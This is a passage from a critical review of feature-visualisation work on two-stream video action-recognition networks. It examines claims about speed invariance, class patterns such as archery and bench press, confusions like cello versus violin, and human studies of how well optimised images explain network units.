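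The argument is good if the two runs started from the same noise. If a unit added an image part to a flow part, the best image would be the same however the flow changed. A change in the image would then mean that the two interact, as they can after the streams join. But Mahendran and Vedaldi's images also varied with the starting noise, and neither video paper compares the change between γ values with the change between random starts. Several runs at each γ would show whether γ changes the image more than the starting noise does.

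The figures show four flow sequences for each unit but only one image, which is labelled γ = 0 for units in the fusion layer. If γ changes the image, the flow sequences for γ = 10, 5 and 1 appear beside an image that wasn't optimised with them. A viewer who combines the beige blob from one setting with the flow from another may see a scene that the optimiser never produced. The figures for the class patterns have the same layout, and the motion in those patterns also depends on γ. Feichtenhofer et al. see pressing in the barbell patterns at γ = 0 and balancing at γ = 10.

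### Have the units become insensitive to speed?

Feichtenhofer and colleagues draw a more ambitious conclusion from the γ series, that "the network has learned speed invariance". In the layers before the fusion, they find that the spatial patterns and directions of motion stay the same as γ changes, while the size of the motion varies. One unit, for example, has blobs moving upwards at every setting, with smaller movements when γ is above zero. They base their conclusion on the fact that all of these patterns "strongly excite the same unit". They say speed invariance would be valuable for recognising running at any speed.

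However, the one-pixel unit would produce the same observations. If its weights form a single slow wave, with one cycle in ten frames, then at each moment the optimised movement has the same direction for all four values of γ, and its size falls from 1 to 0.72, 0.34 and 0.21. This unit is not invariant to speed, since halving every displacement halves its value. We therefore can't use the preserved direction to distinguish a speed-invariant unit from one whose value is proportional to speed.

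The inference depends on the statement that every version excites the unit strongly, but neither paper gives the unit's value at each γ. The bar charts of activations in the journal version show the highest values on real test clips instead. The optimiser computes the unit's value at every step, so reporting it would have taken only four numbers per unit. In the second one-pixel example, the value at γ = 10 is 12% of the value at γ = 0, even though the pattern is the best possible one under that penalty. Real units might keep much more of their value, but nobody can tell from the patterns alone.

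Looking at the motion doesn't help either, because the display stretches each pattern's values to fill the colour range. In the one-pixel example, 4 and −2 at γ = 0 would appear in the same two colours as 1.07 and 0.93 at γ = 10, so the two films would look identical. A real pattern has many pixels, so viewers can at least see how far a shape travels across the frame.

The captions for the Billiards unit suggest that the relative speed of these patterns is easy to misjudge. The 2018 paper calls the first pattern slow and the next intermediate, with motion "varying faster in time". The journal version gives γ = 1 for the first and γ = 5 for the next, which makes the second slower, and changes the wording to "varying differently". If both papers show the same sequences, the people who made them initially had the order of speeds backwards.

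Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) use a stricter test in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, requiring an invariant unit to be both robust and selective. They choose a threshold that the unit exceeds for only 1% of random inputs. They then transform inputs that activate the unit almost maximally and measure how often it still exceeds the threshold. The score is this rate divided by the rate for random inputs. A unit that exceeds the threshold for 80% of the transformed inputs scores 80, but one that is always active scores 1, because it is just as active for random inputs.

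Goodfellow et al. tested shifts and rotations of images, but the same procedure would work for speed. One could take a unit's best flow sequence, play the same movement at half or double speed, and record the unit's values. The selectivity part of the test matters here because a unit that responds to nearly any movement will also respond to slow and fast running. Feichtenhofer et al. observe strong activity over a broad set of classes in the fusion layer.

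A single optimum is also a poor guide to invariance. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, using two kinds of brain cell. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation in a certain position, while a complex cell responds to such stripes in any position. Real complex cells probably respond slightly unevenly across positions, so one position gives the highest response even if every other position gives more than 80% of it. Activation maximisation finds that one position, and the resulting image looks exactly like the one for a simple cell. For a simulated complex cell, four of six runs ended at the same image.

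Cadena et al. optimise a whole batch of images at once. Their objective includes the activations, a term for resemblance to natural images, and a reward for the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. They raise this reward as far as they can while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. For units in a middle layer of VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, the smallest distance at least doubled and in some cases grew a hundredfold. It grew much less in the same network with random weights, which suggests that the units learned their tolerance.

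Like this procedure, varying γ produces several different inputs for one unit, but it doesn't check their activation. How much loss to allow is a matter of judgement. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for images very different from the optimum that kept a class output high, and describe an average drop of 34% as minor. Their images would fail the 90% rule, but a reader who knows the drop can decide whether to call the unit invariant. Readers can't judge the flow patterns this way because there is no figure for their drop in activation.

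Playing real clips faster or slower also tests the effect of speed directly. *T-RECS* (Ganesh, Hofesmann and colleagues, 2018) did this with four types of action recognition network, at speeds from 0.2 to 3 times the original. The clips came from HMDB51, a dataset of 51 actions from films and websites. One network, I3D, was 50 percentage points more accurate on the class "jump" at its best speed than at its worst. In one example, I3D classified a hug correctly at the original speed but got both a slower and a faster version wrong.

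No single speed was best for every class. For a network that processes the frames in order, faster playback gave the best accuracy for "hug" but had the opposite effect on "sword". When Ganesh et al. trained on clips at many different speeds, the gap for "jump" fell from 50 points to 6.7. Training on ordinary clips had evidently not made I3D robust to changes in speed, at least for that class.

These results don't directly contradict the claim about hidden units. The fusion network wasn't among the four, and a network could contain many units that are insensitive to speed while its class outputs depend on units that aren't. Resampling also changes more than speed, because slowed clips contain blended frames and a fixed number of input frames covers less of a slower action. Still, given these results, speed invariance across a whole network would be surprising. Feichtenhofer et al. varied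 γ only for the VGG-16 fusion network, so even the suggestive evidence comes from one network.

### Penalising change in features instead

Feichtenhofer et al. justify penalising change over time partly by citing theories of learning in the brain. On these theories, the brain recognises objects by building a representation that changes slowly even when the input changes quickly. As a child runs past, the light on the retina varies from moment to moment, but the representation of "child" stays active. The γ penalty instead slows down the input itself.

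A later method applies the idea to the representation. Stergiou and Deligiannis, in *Leaping Into Memories* (2023), present LEAPS, which optimises a colour video rather than an image and a flow sequence. Its coherence penalty compares the features that the network computes at two times $t_1$ and $t_2$:

$$R_{coh} = \begin{cases} \lVert z_L(t_1) - z_L(t_2) \rVert_1 & \text{if the times are consecutive} \\ \max\big(0,\ \delta - \lVert z_L(t_1) - z_L(t_2) \rVert_1\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

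Here $z_L(t)$ is the list of last-layer features at time $t$, the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences, and $\delta$ is 1. Consecutive moments should have similar features, while moments further apart should differ by at least $\delta$. A completely still video would therefore receive a penalty of $\delta$ for each pair of moments that aren't neighbours. The γ penalty, by contrast, is zero for a sequence that never changes.

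Stergiou and Deligiannis compared two versions of the penalty on a video for the class "zumba". The video had consistent movement when they applied the penalty to the last layer only, but little or no change between frames when they applied it to every layer. They concluded that the penalty is too strong when it covers all layers. A likely reason is that features in the early layers depend on small regions of the frame, so they change whenever a dancer's arm moves, even though she is still doing zumba. Penalising those changes therefore penalises the movement, whereas features in the last layer can stay roughly constant while the arm moves.

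By this reasoning, γ should be the harshest penalty, because it applies to the input rather than to a later layer. The flow patterns still move, because an unchanging flow sequence represents steady movement, whereas an unchanging colour video is a still image. This difference also makes it hard to apply results from one penalty to the other. A LEAPS video of zumba can show arms going back and forth with little change in the last layer, but in a flow sequence every reversal of direction increases the γ penalty.

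LEAPS videos can also vary in pace. In one for "doing aerobics", some successive frames differ a lot and others barely at all, with a rhythm similar to that of the real clip that guided the optimisation. LEAPS doesn't copy the clip's timing directly, because it compares the two videos through features averaged over time. But this is only one example, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

The coherence penalty also has a drawback, because it is computed from the features of the network under study. A change over time that barely alters one network's last-layer features may be penalised heavily for another network. The smoothness of a LEAPS video therefore depends partly on how sensitive its network's features are to change. γ, by contrast, has the same definition for every network, so if two networks produce different patterns at the same γ, the penalty on temporal change is not the source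 of the difference.

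## What do the archery, bench-press and other class patterns show?

In the journal version, Feichtenhofer and colleagues publish patterns for eleven of the 101 UCF101 classes. Five are examples of what class outputs respond to. The other six come in pairs, and explain why the network confuses two classes or manages to separate them. They read the first five like this:

| Class | Optimised image | Optimised flow |
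|---|---|---|
| Archery | The long shape of a bow, in position | An arrow shooting |
| BabyCrawling | Parts of a baby's face | Arms and head moving |
| PlayingFlute | Eyes and arms | Arms moving below the flute |
| CleanAndJerk | Barbells and heads | An upright body pressing the weight (γ = 0) or balancing it (γ = 10) |
| BenchPress | Barbells and heads | The same, but with the body lying down |

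For Archery, they mention the bow and the arrow but don't say which input contains the bow. The table lists the bow under the image because an archer holds it nearly still, and still objects produce no optical flow.

They conclude from these five that the class outputs are "well matched to their classes". They note that the Archery features are "markedly distinct" from those of the other classes, but this is weak evidence for a match, because an accurate network must have outputs that respond to different things, and archers, babies and flautists differ in almost every respect. The conclusion must rest on whether the patterns contain the particular things in the table.

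### What the flow shows by itself

The arrow is the most doubtful item, because the flow from real archery clips probably contains very little of its flight. An arrow leaves a modern bow at about 50 metres per second, so at 25 frames a second it travels two metres between frames, which is half the width of a picture four metres across. Optical-flow programs rarely follow anything so thin over that distance. The flow should contain the arm drawing back, the hand springing away from the string and perhaps the bow tipping forward after the shot. If something darts across the optimised flow, the network may have learned it from one of those movements, and the label "Archery" makes it look like an arrow. Looking for arrows in the flow of the training clips would settle this.

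Reading PlayingFlute as "moving arms below the flute" also depends on the image, because the flute hardly moves and a viewer has to get it from the image or from the label. Combining the image and the flow is legitimate in the fusion network, because the optimiser adjusts them together (though the printed image goes with only one of the four γ settings). But someone who saw only the flow would just see some things moving in the lower part of the frame. In BabyCrawling, viewers likewise need the face in the image to recognise the moving parts as a baby's arms and head.

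The patterns for the barbell classes match their names better. Feichtenhofer and colleagues point to the regions beneath the weights, which are relatively vertical for CleanAndJerk and relatively horizontal for BenchPress, especially in the flow. The images don't distinguish the two lifts nearly as well, since both contain barbells and heads. The difference between the flow patterns is also easier to test than a resemblance to an action. A viewer who knows what the lifts look like should be able to tell which pattern is which when shown the two in random order.

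The flow pattern distinguishes the lifts here by posture, as shown in the outline of the body under the weight. Flow can show posture because everything that moves together appears as a region with a shape, so a flow field contains a rough silhouette as well as direction and speed. When a flow pattern looks like its class, the network may therefore have learned how the body moves, what shape it has while moving, or both. "Balancing" is an even weaker description of movement, because γ = 10 would slow down whatever the body was doing.

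Sofia Broomé of the Swedish university KTH, an outside reader, had a similar impression of the two inputs. In slides about the 2018 paper by Feichtenhofer and colleagues, prepared for a reading group that December, she called the motion in the class patterns "striking" and the appearance "not as specific (faces, barbells)". According to the published descriptions, four of the five images contain a face, a head or eyes, as do most videos of people.

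### How much comes from the label

The figure shows each of the five patterns with the name of its class and 15 frames from a real clip of the action. Feichtenhofer and colleagues say that, unlike studies that name units by looking up which labelled pictures excite them, their method works "without appeal to any signal at the input" and so avoids bias from a particular set of samples. That is nearly true of the optimisation, which uses real clips only to scale each unit's value. But the real frames can bias how a reader interprets the patterns, because someone who has just seen an archer knows what to look for in the coloured blobs.

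An easy test would be to hide the names and frames and ask viewers to match the five patterns to the five names. Guessing would give one correct match on average, so an average of four would be strong evidence that viewers can tell which pattern belongs to which action. Choosing from all 101 names would be much harder, and would also test whether the flute pattern looks like a flute or only more like a flute than a barbell. Neither version of the paper reports such a test, although other researchers have run controlled studies of how people interpret patterns for still images.

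Judging only from the descriptions, some patterns are probably easier to recognise without the class label than others. A bar with weights next to a head suggests weightlifting to almost anyone. A long curved shape might suggest a bow or a branch. Eyes and arms could belong to any of dozens of UCF101 classes, so the PlayingFlute reading seems to depend most on the label. The patterns may therefore resemble the named actions only for some classes, and a single verdict on "the class prediction units" hides that variation.

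The published classes are also a selection. Feichtenhofer and colleagues don't say how they chose their five classes, and Archery and the barbell lifts involve large, distinctive equipment. Eleven classes out of 101 are enough to show that readable patterns exist, but not how common they are.

### The dumbbell with an arm

A well-known example from image networks shows how a class name and what the network has learned can differ. In *Inceptionism*, a 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka applied activation maximisation to the class outputs of an image classifier and proposed using the resulting images to check what a network had learned. For example, a network should have learned that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, and to ignore its colour and size, which can vary.

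Their images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but also a weightlifter's muscular arm. They wrote that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell", and suggested that it may never have been shown one without an arm holding it. In the post, they don't mention searching the training photographs, so this remained a guess.

By the same standard, the barbell only accompanies what the label "CleanAndJerk" names, which is a movement, just as the arm only accompanies the object named by "dumbbell". Beginners practise the clean and jerk with a wooden stick, and an output that had learned the movement should recognise it then too. Yet Mordvintsev and colleagues counted the arm against their network, while the barbell was counted in favour of the video network. Barbells are much more closely tied to weightlifting than arms are to dumbbells, and lifters rarely use a stick,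 but a barbell in the image shows only that the output responds to the equipment, so the evidence for the movement has to come from the flow.

The blog page now has a text description of the dumbbell picture for people who can't see it. The description mentions distorted dumbbells resting on a flat surface but leaves out the arm, which is the point of the picture. Perhaps whoever added it didn't look carefully, but the arm also seems to be easier to see after reading the paragraph that points it out.

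### Two more datasets

The journal version adds class patterns from two other networks. One, trained on HMDB51, is a Temporal Segment Network, a two-stream design that samples several moments across a clip. Feichtenhofer and colleagues show patterns for 20 of the 51 classes, including "pour", "hug" and "shoot gun", and see "clearly recognizable pattern structure" in them. They list pull-up, flic-flac, golf, ride horse, shake hands, shoot bow and shoot gun among the most distinctive. The only other class pattern they describe in any detail is "ride bike", where the image has spokes or bicycle frames and the flow has the movement of a cyclist seen from the front.

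In this network the streams have separate class outputs, so the image cannot influence which flow raises the motion stream's score. If viewers can recognise the cyclist in the flow, the motion stream must have learned something like a cyclist without using the spokes in the image. These patterns are therefore better evidence of what the network learned about motion than the ones from the fusion network.

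The HMDB51 patterns are less independent of the UCF101 results than they appear. The network was trained on UCF101 before HMDB51, and UCF101 also has classes for archery, pull-ups, horse riding and golf. A readable pattern for "shoot bow" may therefore depend heavily on the UCF101 archery clips. "Shake hands" and "shoot gun" have no obvious counterpart in UCF101, so their patterns are better independent evidence.

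The other network, trained on Kinetics, allows a comparison between classes that the appearance stream finds easy and classes that it finds hard. The text speaks of 20 sample classes, but the figure names 15, in three rows:

| Row | Classes | Accuracy of the appearance stream |
|---|---|---|
| Top | assembling computer, playing squash or racquetball, paragliding, playing chess, sled dog racing | above 90% |
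| Middle | sword fighting, sticking tongue out, waiting in line, playing ukulele, making pizza | not given |
| Bottom | slapping, sniffing, headbutting, faceplanting, sneezing | below 15% |

Feichtenhofer and colleagues find clear objects in the top-row images, such as the chess and squash games. Their only comment on the bottom row is that its classes are hard to recognise from appearance.

This comparison partly answers the objection that researchers chose the penalties to make patterns readable. All 15 patterns presumably had the same penalties, and each stream's patterns come from a single network. If the chess pattern is readable and the sneezing pattern isn't, the penalties alone can't have produced the chess game.

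But the rows differ in more than accuracy. Chess has a distinctive board, while a sneeze in a photograph can look like a number of other facial expressions, so even a perfect image for "sneezing" might be as hard to recognise as the current one. A useful test would be a class that has a distinctive object but that the network gets wrong. If its image were clear, readability would reflect the presence of an object rather than how well the network had learned the class.

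The classes in the bottom row would have been the best ones for studying motion, because a slap, a headbutt and a fall onto the face are defined almost entirely by how somebody moves, and the appearance stream is nearly useless for them. The figure includes flow patterns for all of them, but the text doesn't describe these patterns or give the motion stream's accuracy on these classes. A flow pattern that someone could identify as a headbutt without being told the class would be stronger evidence of learned motion than an archery pattern that is recognisable partly from the bow.

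In the journal version, many units in the middle layers of the HMDB51 network have patterns that are hard to interpret. Feichtenhofer and colleagues suggest that these may come from overfitting, because the network has more capacity than the task requires. That may be right, but it treats readable patterns as evidence of meaningful features while explaining unreadable ones as a result of excess capacity. Units could also be useful in combinations that have no name.

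### Checking names against real clips

For some hidden units, the journal version adds a bar chart that a picture cannot replace. To make it, Feichtenhofer and colleagues ran the test clips through the network, recorded the highest value that the unit reached for each class, and plotted the ten classes with the highest values. The 2018 paper had already given several of these units a name on the basis of their patterns, so the charts provide a small test of how well that works. (The Billiards unit is a poor test, since the journal version introduces it as the layer's strongest unit for billiards clips.) Four others have both a name from 2018 and a chart:

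| Unit | Named in 2018 for | Highest classes on test clips, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion layer, f002 | PlayingFlute | PlayingFlute, Fencing, YoYo |
| fc6, f014 | VolleyballSpiking | Basketball, BasketballDunk, VolleyballSpiking |
| fc6, f015 | PlayingFlute | PlayingFlute, PlayingCello, PlayingGuitar |
| fc7, f006 | CleanAndJerk | CleanAndJerk, BenchPress, JumpingJack |

The name from 2018 is the class with the highest value in three of the four cases, and it comes third in the fourth. Random guessing would pick the top class about once in a hundred times, so the patterns seem to carry information about their units. The result would be more convincing if we knew that nobody had looked at the activations before choosing the names, and if the units were a random sample. Feichtenhofer and colleagues also named the PlayingFlute unit in fc6 and the CleanAndJerk unit partly because their patterns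 resembled those of the class outputs, which is easier to see than the actions themselves.

The fc6 unit in the second row shows how flexible the readings can be. In 2018 its pattern was described as one that "could resemble" volleyball spiking. The journal version, with the chart beside the pattern, connects the fc6 units to basketball and flute playing instead. Assuming the units kept the same numbering, these are two readings of the same unit. Its pattern was compatible with either sport, since both have people reaching upwards for a ball.

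The charts are most useful for showing what else a unit responds to. The fc7 unit responds most strongly to CleanAndJerk and BenchPress, followed by jumping jacks, lunges, a boxing speed bag, pull-ups, push-ups, squats, a punching bag and punching. In 2018, this unit's pattern was used to illustrate an upright lifter, in contrast to another fc7 unit with a lying one. The chart makes it look more like a unit for physical exercise in general, since BenchPress ranks second even though the lifter is lying down. One wouldn't guess from the picture alone that push-ups excite the unit.

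The pattern for the flute unit in the fusion layer appears to combine something like lips with a long horizontal object that moves slightly up and down. The unit's second-highest class is Fencing, where masks cover the lips but a long thin object is still present, so the object may matter more than the lips. Another unit in the same layer responds most to a punching bag, punching, head massage and cliff diving, which no single name obviously covers.

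Each bar in the charts shows only the highest value from any clip in that class. A unit that responds to a single strange basketball clip can therefore have as long a bar for Basketball as a unit that responds to every basketball clip. Showing the average for each class next to the maximum would separate these cases. The charts also don't show which part of a clip the unit responded to. A unit with high values for bench presses and squats could be responding to bodies moving up and down or to the inside of a gym.

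There are no such charts for the class outputs. Measuring the Archery output on videos of every other class would show which other actions also produce a high Archery value.

### Cellos and violins

Feichtenhofer and colleagues also use class patterns to explain the network's mistakes. In their first example, the network classifies 15% of PlayingCello videos as PlayingViolin. They compare the two patterns and conclude that the difference has to do with the instrument's alignment, which is vertical for the cello and horizontal for the violin. They say this agrees with the confused videos, in which the violins are not horizontal.

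In the 2018 paper, Feichtenhofer and colleagues assigned the directions the other way round, with "horizontal" for the cello and "vertical" for the violin, and said that the violins in the confused videos were not vertical. This wording was in both the January 2018 preprint and the version published that year, so they changed it in the journal version.

A simple mistake seems the most likely explanation, since the two words are easy to swap and the journal version matches how people hold the instruments. The original words may also have described the bowing. A cellist's bow travels from side to side, while a violinist's often moves up and down as well, and the bow's movement would show up more readily in the flow than the instrument's. In that case, the 2018 directions would have described the movement reasonably well but been wrongly labelled.

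The discrepancy between the captions matters because the main text of both versions also says that the explanation agrees with the misclassified videos. In the 2018 version, the explanation was that the violins in those videos weren't vertical, but that is true of nearly every violin clip, including the ones the network classifies correctly. Since opposite explanations were both said to agree with the videos, the comparison can't have been very strict.

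The correction left another problem. If the network mistakes cello videos for violin videos, the misclassified clips show cellos, so the explanation should be about cellos that aren't upright, but both versions mention violins. Perhaps the network also mistook violin videos for cello videos, or "violins" is a second slip.

The number of clips is also small. An average class has about 37 clips in a test split, so 15% is five or six, roughly what one long source video contributes. One cellist filmed from an unusual angle, or in a room like the violinists' rooms, could account for all of them. Alignment is a plausible explanation, but it looks fitted to the mistakes after the fact, whatever happened to the two words. A simple test would be to tilt real cello clips and their flow by various angles and check whether the PlayingViolin score rises as the PlayingCello score falls.

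### Toothbrushes and razors

BrushingTeeth and ShavingBeard are among the classes that the network confuses most. Feichtenhofer and colleagues find that the patterns for these two classes are very similar. Both show a face and lips in the image and a straight object moving near the face in the flow, but neither has the small details that distinguish a toothbrush from a razor. The researchers infer that the network hasn't captured these details, and suggest extra training that concentrates on them.

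The similarity between the patterns is consistent with the classifier's mistakes, and in this case the interpretation doesn't depend on distinguishing orientations. But the details missing from the patterns are weaker evidence than they seem, because optimising each class output separately tends to hide the differences between classes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the network measures three things: the amount of stick movement near the face ($a$), foam around the mouth ($b$) and foam on the cheeks ($c$). The two class outputs are

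$$S_{\text{teeth}} = 5a + b \qquad\qquad S_{\text{beard}} = 5a + c$$

With a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2 + c^2)$, the best input for BrushingTeeth has $a = 5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, and the best for ShavingBeard has $a = 5$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$. Both patterns are almost entirely a moving stick. If foam is fine detail and the smoothness penalty penalises foam ten times as heavily, its amount falls from 1 to 0.1 and no viewer would notice it. The network still separates the classes whenever the foam is in the right place, because the stick cancels out and the difference between the scores is $b - c$.

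Maximising that difference would give a pattern with foam around the mouth, less foam than usual on the cheeks and no stick. In the real network, maximising the BrushingTeeth score minus the ShavingBeard score would show whether it has learned any difference between the two actions. If the resulting pattern still contained nothing recognisable, the case for extra training on toothbrushes and razors would be stronger. The printed patterns don't show whether the network lacks these details or gives them a small weight.

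### Eyes that move

The third pair, ApplyEyeMakeup and ApplyLipstick, look alike because both show a face and a hand holding a small applicator, but the network classifies both correctly more than 90% of the time. Feichtenhofer and colleagues were curious how it did so. They found the facial features and moving applicators they expected in the patterns, but they were surprised to find moving eyes in the flow for ApplyLipstick. They infer that the network separates the classes at least partly by whether the eyes move. People in the lipstick videos tend to move their eyes, while people putting on eye make-up keep them still.

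The reading of the ApplyLipstick pattern as moving eyes is the most persuasive of the eleven, because it doesn't come from the label, which would lead a viewer to expect a mouth. A viewer who knows the Archery label expects a bow, so it is hard to know how much of the bow seen in that pattern comes from the network's weights and how much from the expectation.

Movement in these patterns is easier to interpret than stillness, however. The penalties push every value in the flow towards zero, so a region stays still unless movement there raises the score. The moving eyes in the ApplyLipstick pattern therefore mean that eye movement raised that output. The still eyes in the ApplyEyeMakeup pattern could mean that eye movement would lower the score or that it makes no difference.

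Feichtenhofer and colleagues write that the moving eyes are "presumably" due to a peculiarity of the dataset, but they don't report counting how often eyes move in the clips of each class. The difference may not be peculiar to UCF101. Anyone with a brush next to their eye has a good reason to keep the eye still, so make-up videos from elsewhere could well show the same difference. It would then be a reliable cue, and the network would still classify such videos correctly.

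It would still count against the concept claim for this class. If eye movement contributes much to the ApplyLipstick score, the score will be too low for someone who puts on lipstick while staring fixedly into a mirror, and too high for someone who glances around without putting any on. The pattern is useful because it doesn't match its class very well, which is hard to reconcile with a general conclusion that the class outputs match theirs. This mismatch was not apparent from the network's accuracy on the two make-up classes.

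The pattern can't show how much the network relies on the movement of the eyes. To test that, one could take real ApplyLipstick clips, set the flow around the eyes to zero, leave the mouth and hand unchanged, and measure how far the score drops. Comparing this with the reverse test would show which movement matters more. Feichtenhofer and colleagues report neither test, so the network's reliance on the eyes remains a good hypothesis suggested by the pattern.

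## Can people tell from an optimised pattern what a unit responds to?

Feichtenhofer and colleagues knew the labels when they described the class patterns, including those for archery and bench press. No published study appears to have shown optimised motion patterns to people who did not know the labels, and Karim and Wildes mention none in their survey's summary of the video work. Nearly all the evidence on how people interpret optimised patterns comes from still images, so it applies to motion patterns only by analogy.

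### Recognising real actions from motion alone

People can recognise at least some actions from motion alone. In *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (2022), ten people watched noise videos made from clips of five UCF101 classes: push-ups, pull-ups, swings, lunges and jumping jacks. Each video moves the pixels of a random noise image according to the optical flow of a real clip. Any single frame is just noise, and the action is visible only when the video plays. After some practice, the participants picked the action from a list of the five "without much trouble". *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) does the same with sparse moving dots instead of dense noise.

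So people can name an action from its optical flow, at least when they have five to choose from and the motion comes from a real body. These viewers saw movement, whereas the published flow patterns represent it in red, green and blue. One could use an optimised flow sequence to move dots in the same way, so that viewers would not have to decode colours. A stack of ten flow fields lasts only 0.4 seconds, so it would have to loop, as the noise videos did.

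### A test with 101 names

In the harder version of the naming test, people would see one optimised flow sequence at a time and choose from all 101 names. Someone guessing at random would get one pattern right on average, and would have about a 0.4% chance of getting five or more. A person could therefore easily score significantly above chance while failing to recognise 96 of the patterns, so the accuracy matters much more than the p-value.

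The same people, or similar ones, should also name the actions in real clips from their flow. If they name only 50% of real archery and weightlifting clips correctly, 40% on the patterns would be an excellent result. Some viewers should see the image alone and others the image with the flow. Each class should have patterns from several random starts and every value of γ.

A list of names gives hints, so a second group could type their own answers. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) used this method with real videos. Participants named the action and its object in up to three words. A program then scored each answer by how close its meaning was to the correct one, with a threshold chosen to agree with manual marking. Scoring by meaning would help with CleanAndJerk, which many people would call weightlifting. The study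 included easy catch trials and replaced seventeen participants who did badly on them.

### Predicting what a unit responds to

Hidden units have no correct name that people could be asked to give, so researchers have tested whether optimised images help people predict a unit's activation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used Inception V1, an image network trained on ImageNet, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In some trials these reference images were optimised, and in others they were photographs.

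Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs, and on correct trials they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. With a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to about 65% and 73%. This condition is the closest to the video figures, which show one flow sequence for each γ.

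In this study, experts in neural networks did no better than lay people, and units that looked easy to interpret gave only slightly higher accuracy than randomly chosen ones. Borowski et al. made the task as easy as possible by choosing photographs from opposite ends of each unit's range of responses, so accuracy on ordinary photographs would probably be lower.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task, closer to the reliance claim, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The participants were 323 online workers and two of the researchers, who did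 only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the workers.

| Reference images | Choosing a photograph (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | Choosing between patches (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimised images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

People scored 60% in the patch task with no information about the unit, presumably because hiding the main object usually affects the unit more than hiding the sky. A rule that always keeps the main object visible scored 63%. Seeing the optimised images added about seven points to people's 60%, and seeing ordinary photographs of the things the unit responds to most strongly added about as much.

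Both studies tested hidden units, and guessing works even better for class outputs. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method called MACO, used the patch task on 19 classes and three networks, including a VGG-16. In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no visualisations were right in 83% of the trials, so the main study, with 191 people, placed the patches differently. The same would happen with video. Anyone would guess that freezing the archer lowers the Archery score more than freezing the trees, so correct answers on such trials would be weak evidence that the pattern helped. Trials would be more informative if they compared two plausible movements, such as those of the eyes and the hand in ApplyLipstick.

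Choosing between two options also lets people succeed by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from an earlier study, in which the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn. That is enough to pick the right photograph, even though it's hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common. Replacing the strongly activating images with uninformative ones tests for this, because accuracy would drop to 50% if the task measured only understanding of the feature. Matching five action patterns to five names would have the same weakness, because a viewer who recognises the barbells and the baby has fewer names to choose from for the rest.

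### High scores without resemblance

A high score is not evidence that an optimised pattern shows the class, because optimised patterns always have high scores. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They evolved images by making random changes and keeping the images to which AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, gave the highest probability for some class.

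In one version, each pixel changed independently, and the images looked like television static. AlexNet still gave the intended class a probability of at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes, but the method failed for most classes, and the median probability was 21.59%. In another version, a small formula generated each image from the pixel coordinates, which favours regular shapes and repetition. The median probability rose to 88.11%, but the images looked like abstract designs.

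Many of the designs made some sense to a viewer who knew the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen et al. concluded that an image needs only features that distinguish a class from the others, and can leave out most of what is typical of it. Many designs also repeated one element, and removing some copies often lowered the probability slightly. By analogy, an Archery flow pattern would need only some movement that is rare in the other 100 classes, and three copies of it might score higher than one.

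These images maximise the probability, while the video patterns maximise the raw score under penalties, so the video patterns should be less strange. But the underlying procedure is the same. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used activation maximisation both to visualise units and to make adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to be misclassified.

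Nguyen and colleagues judged their images unrecognisable. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 48 of the images to 200 people and asked which of two labels the machine had given each one. People chose the machine's label over a random one 74% of the time. Another 200 people chose from all 48 labels at once. For 63% of the images, the machine's label was among their five most popular answers, compared with 10.4% for random guessing. Results were similar when people had to say what the image was.

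*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes what this agreement means. In its experiments, agreement varied a lot between people and images, and much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. People seldom chose the machine's label when the alternatives included labels that also fitted those features, and agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for such factors.

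The choice of wrong answers therefore matters a great deal when testing motion patterns. People who see a thin object moving near a face could easily choose PlayingFlute over Billiards, but the pattern fits BrushingTeeth and ShavingBeard just as well. The full UCF101 list already includes such similar classes, which is another reason to prefer it to a choice of two or five.

### Where readability comes from

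The penalties described earlier are one way to get from static to something readable. Another is to change how the network learns. In adversarial training, every training image first receives the small alteration that most increases the network's error, and the weights then adjust to classify the altered image correctly:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \text{loss}(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

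Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ its label, $\delta$ the alteration and $\varepsilon$ its maximum size. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran found in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) that maximising the class scores of a network trained this way was enough to generate recognisable images, fill in missing parts of photographs and turn one kind of object into another. The same procedure makes only imperceptible and meaningless changes with an ordinary classifier, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022).

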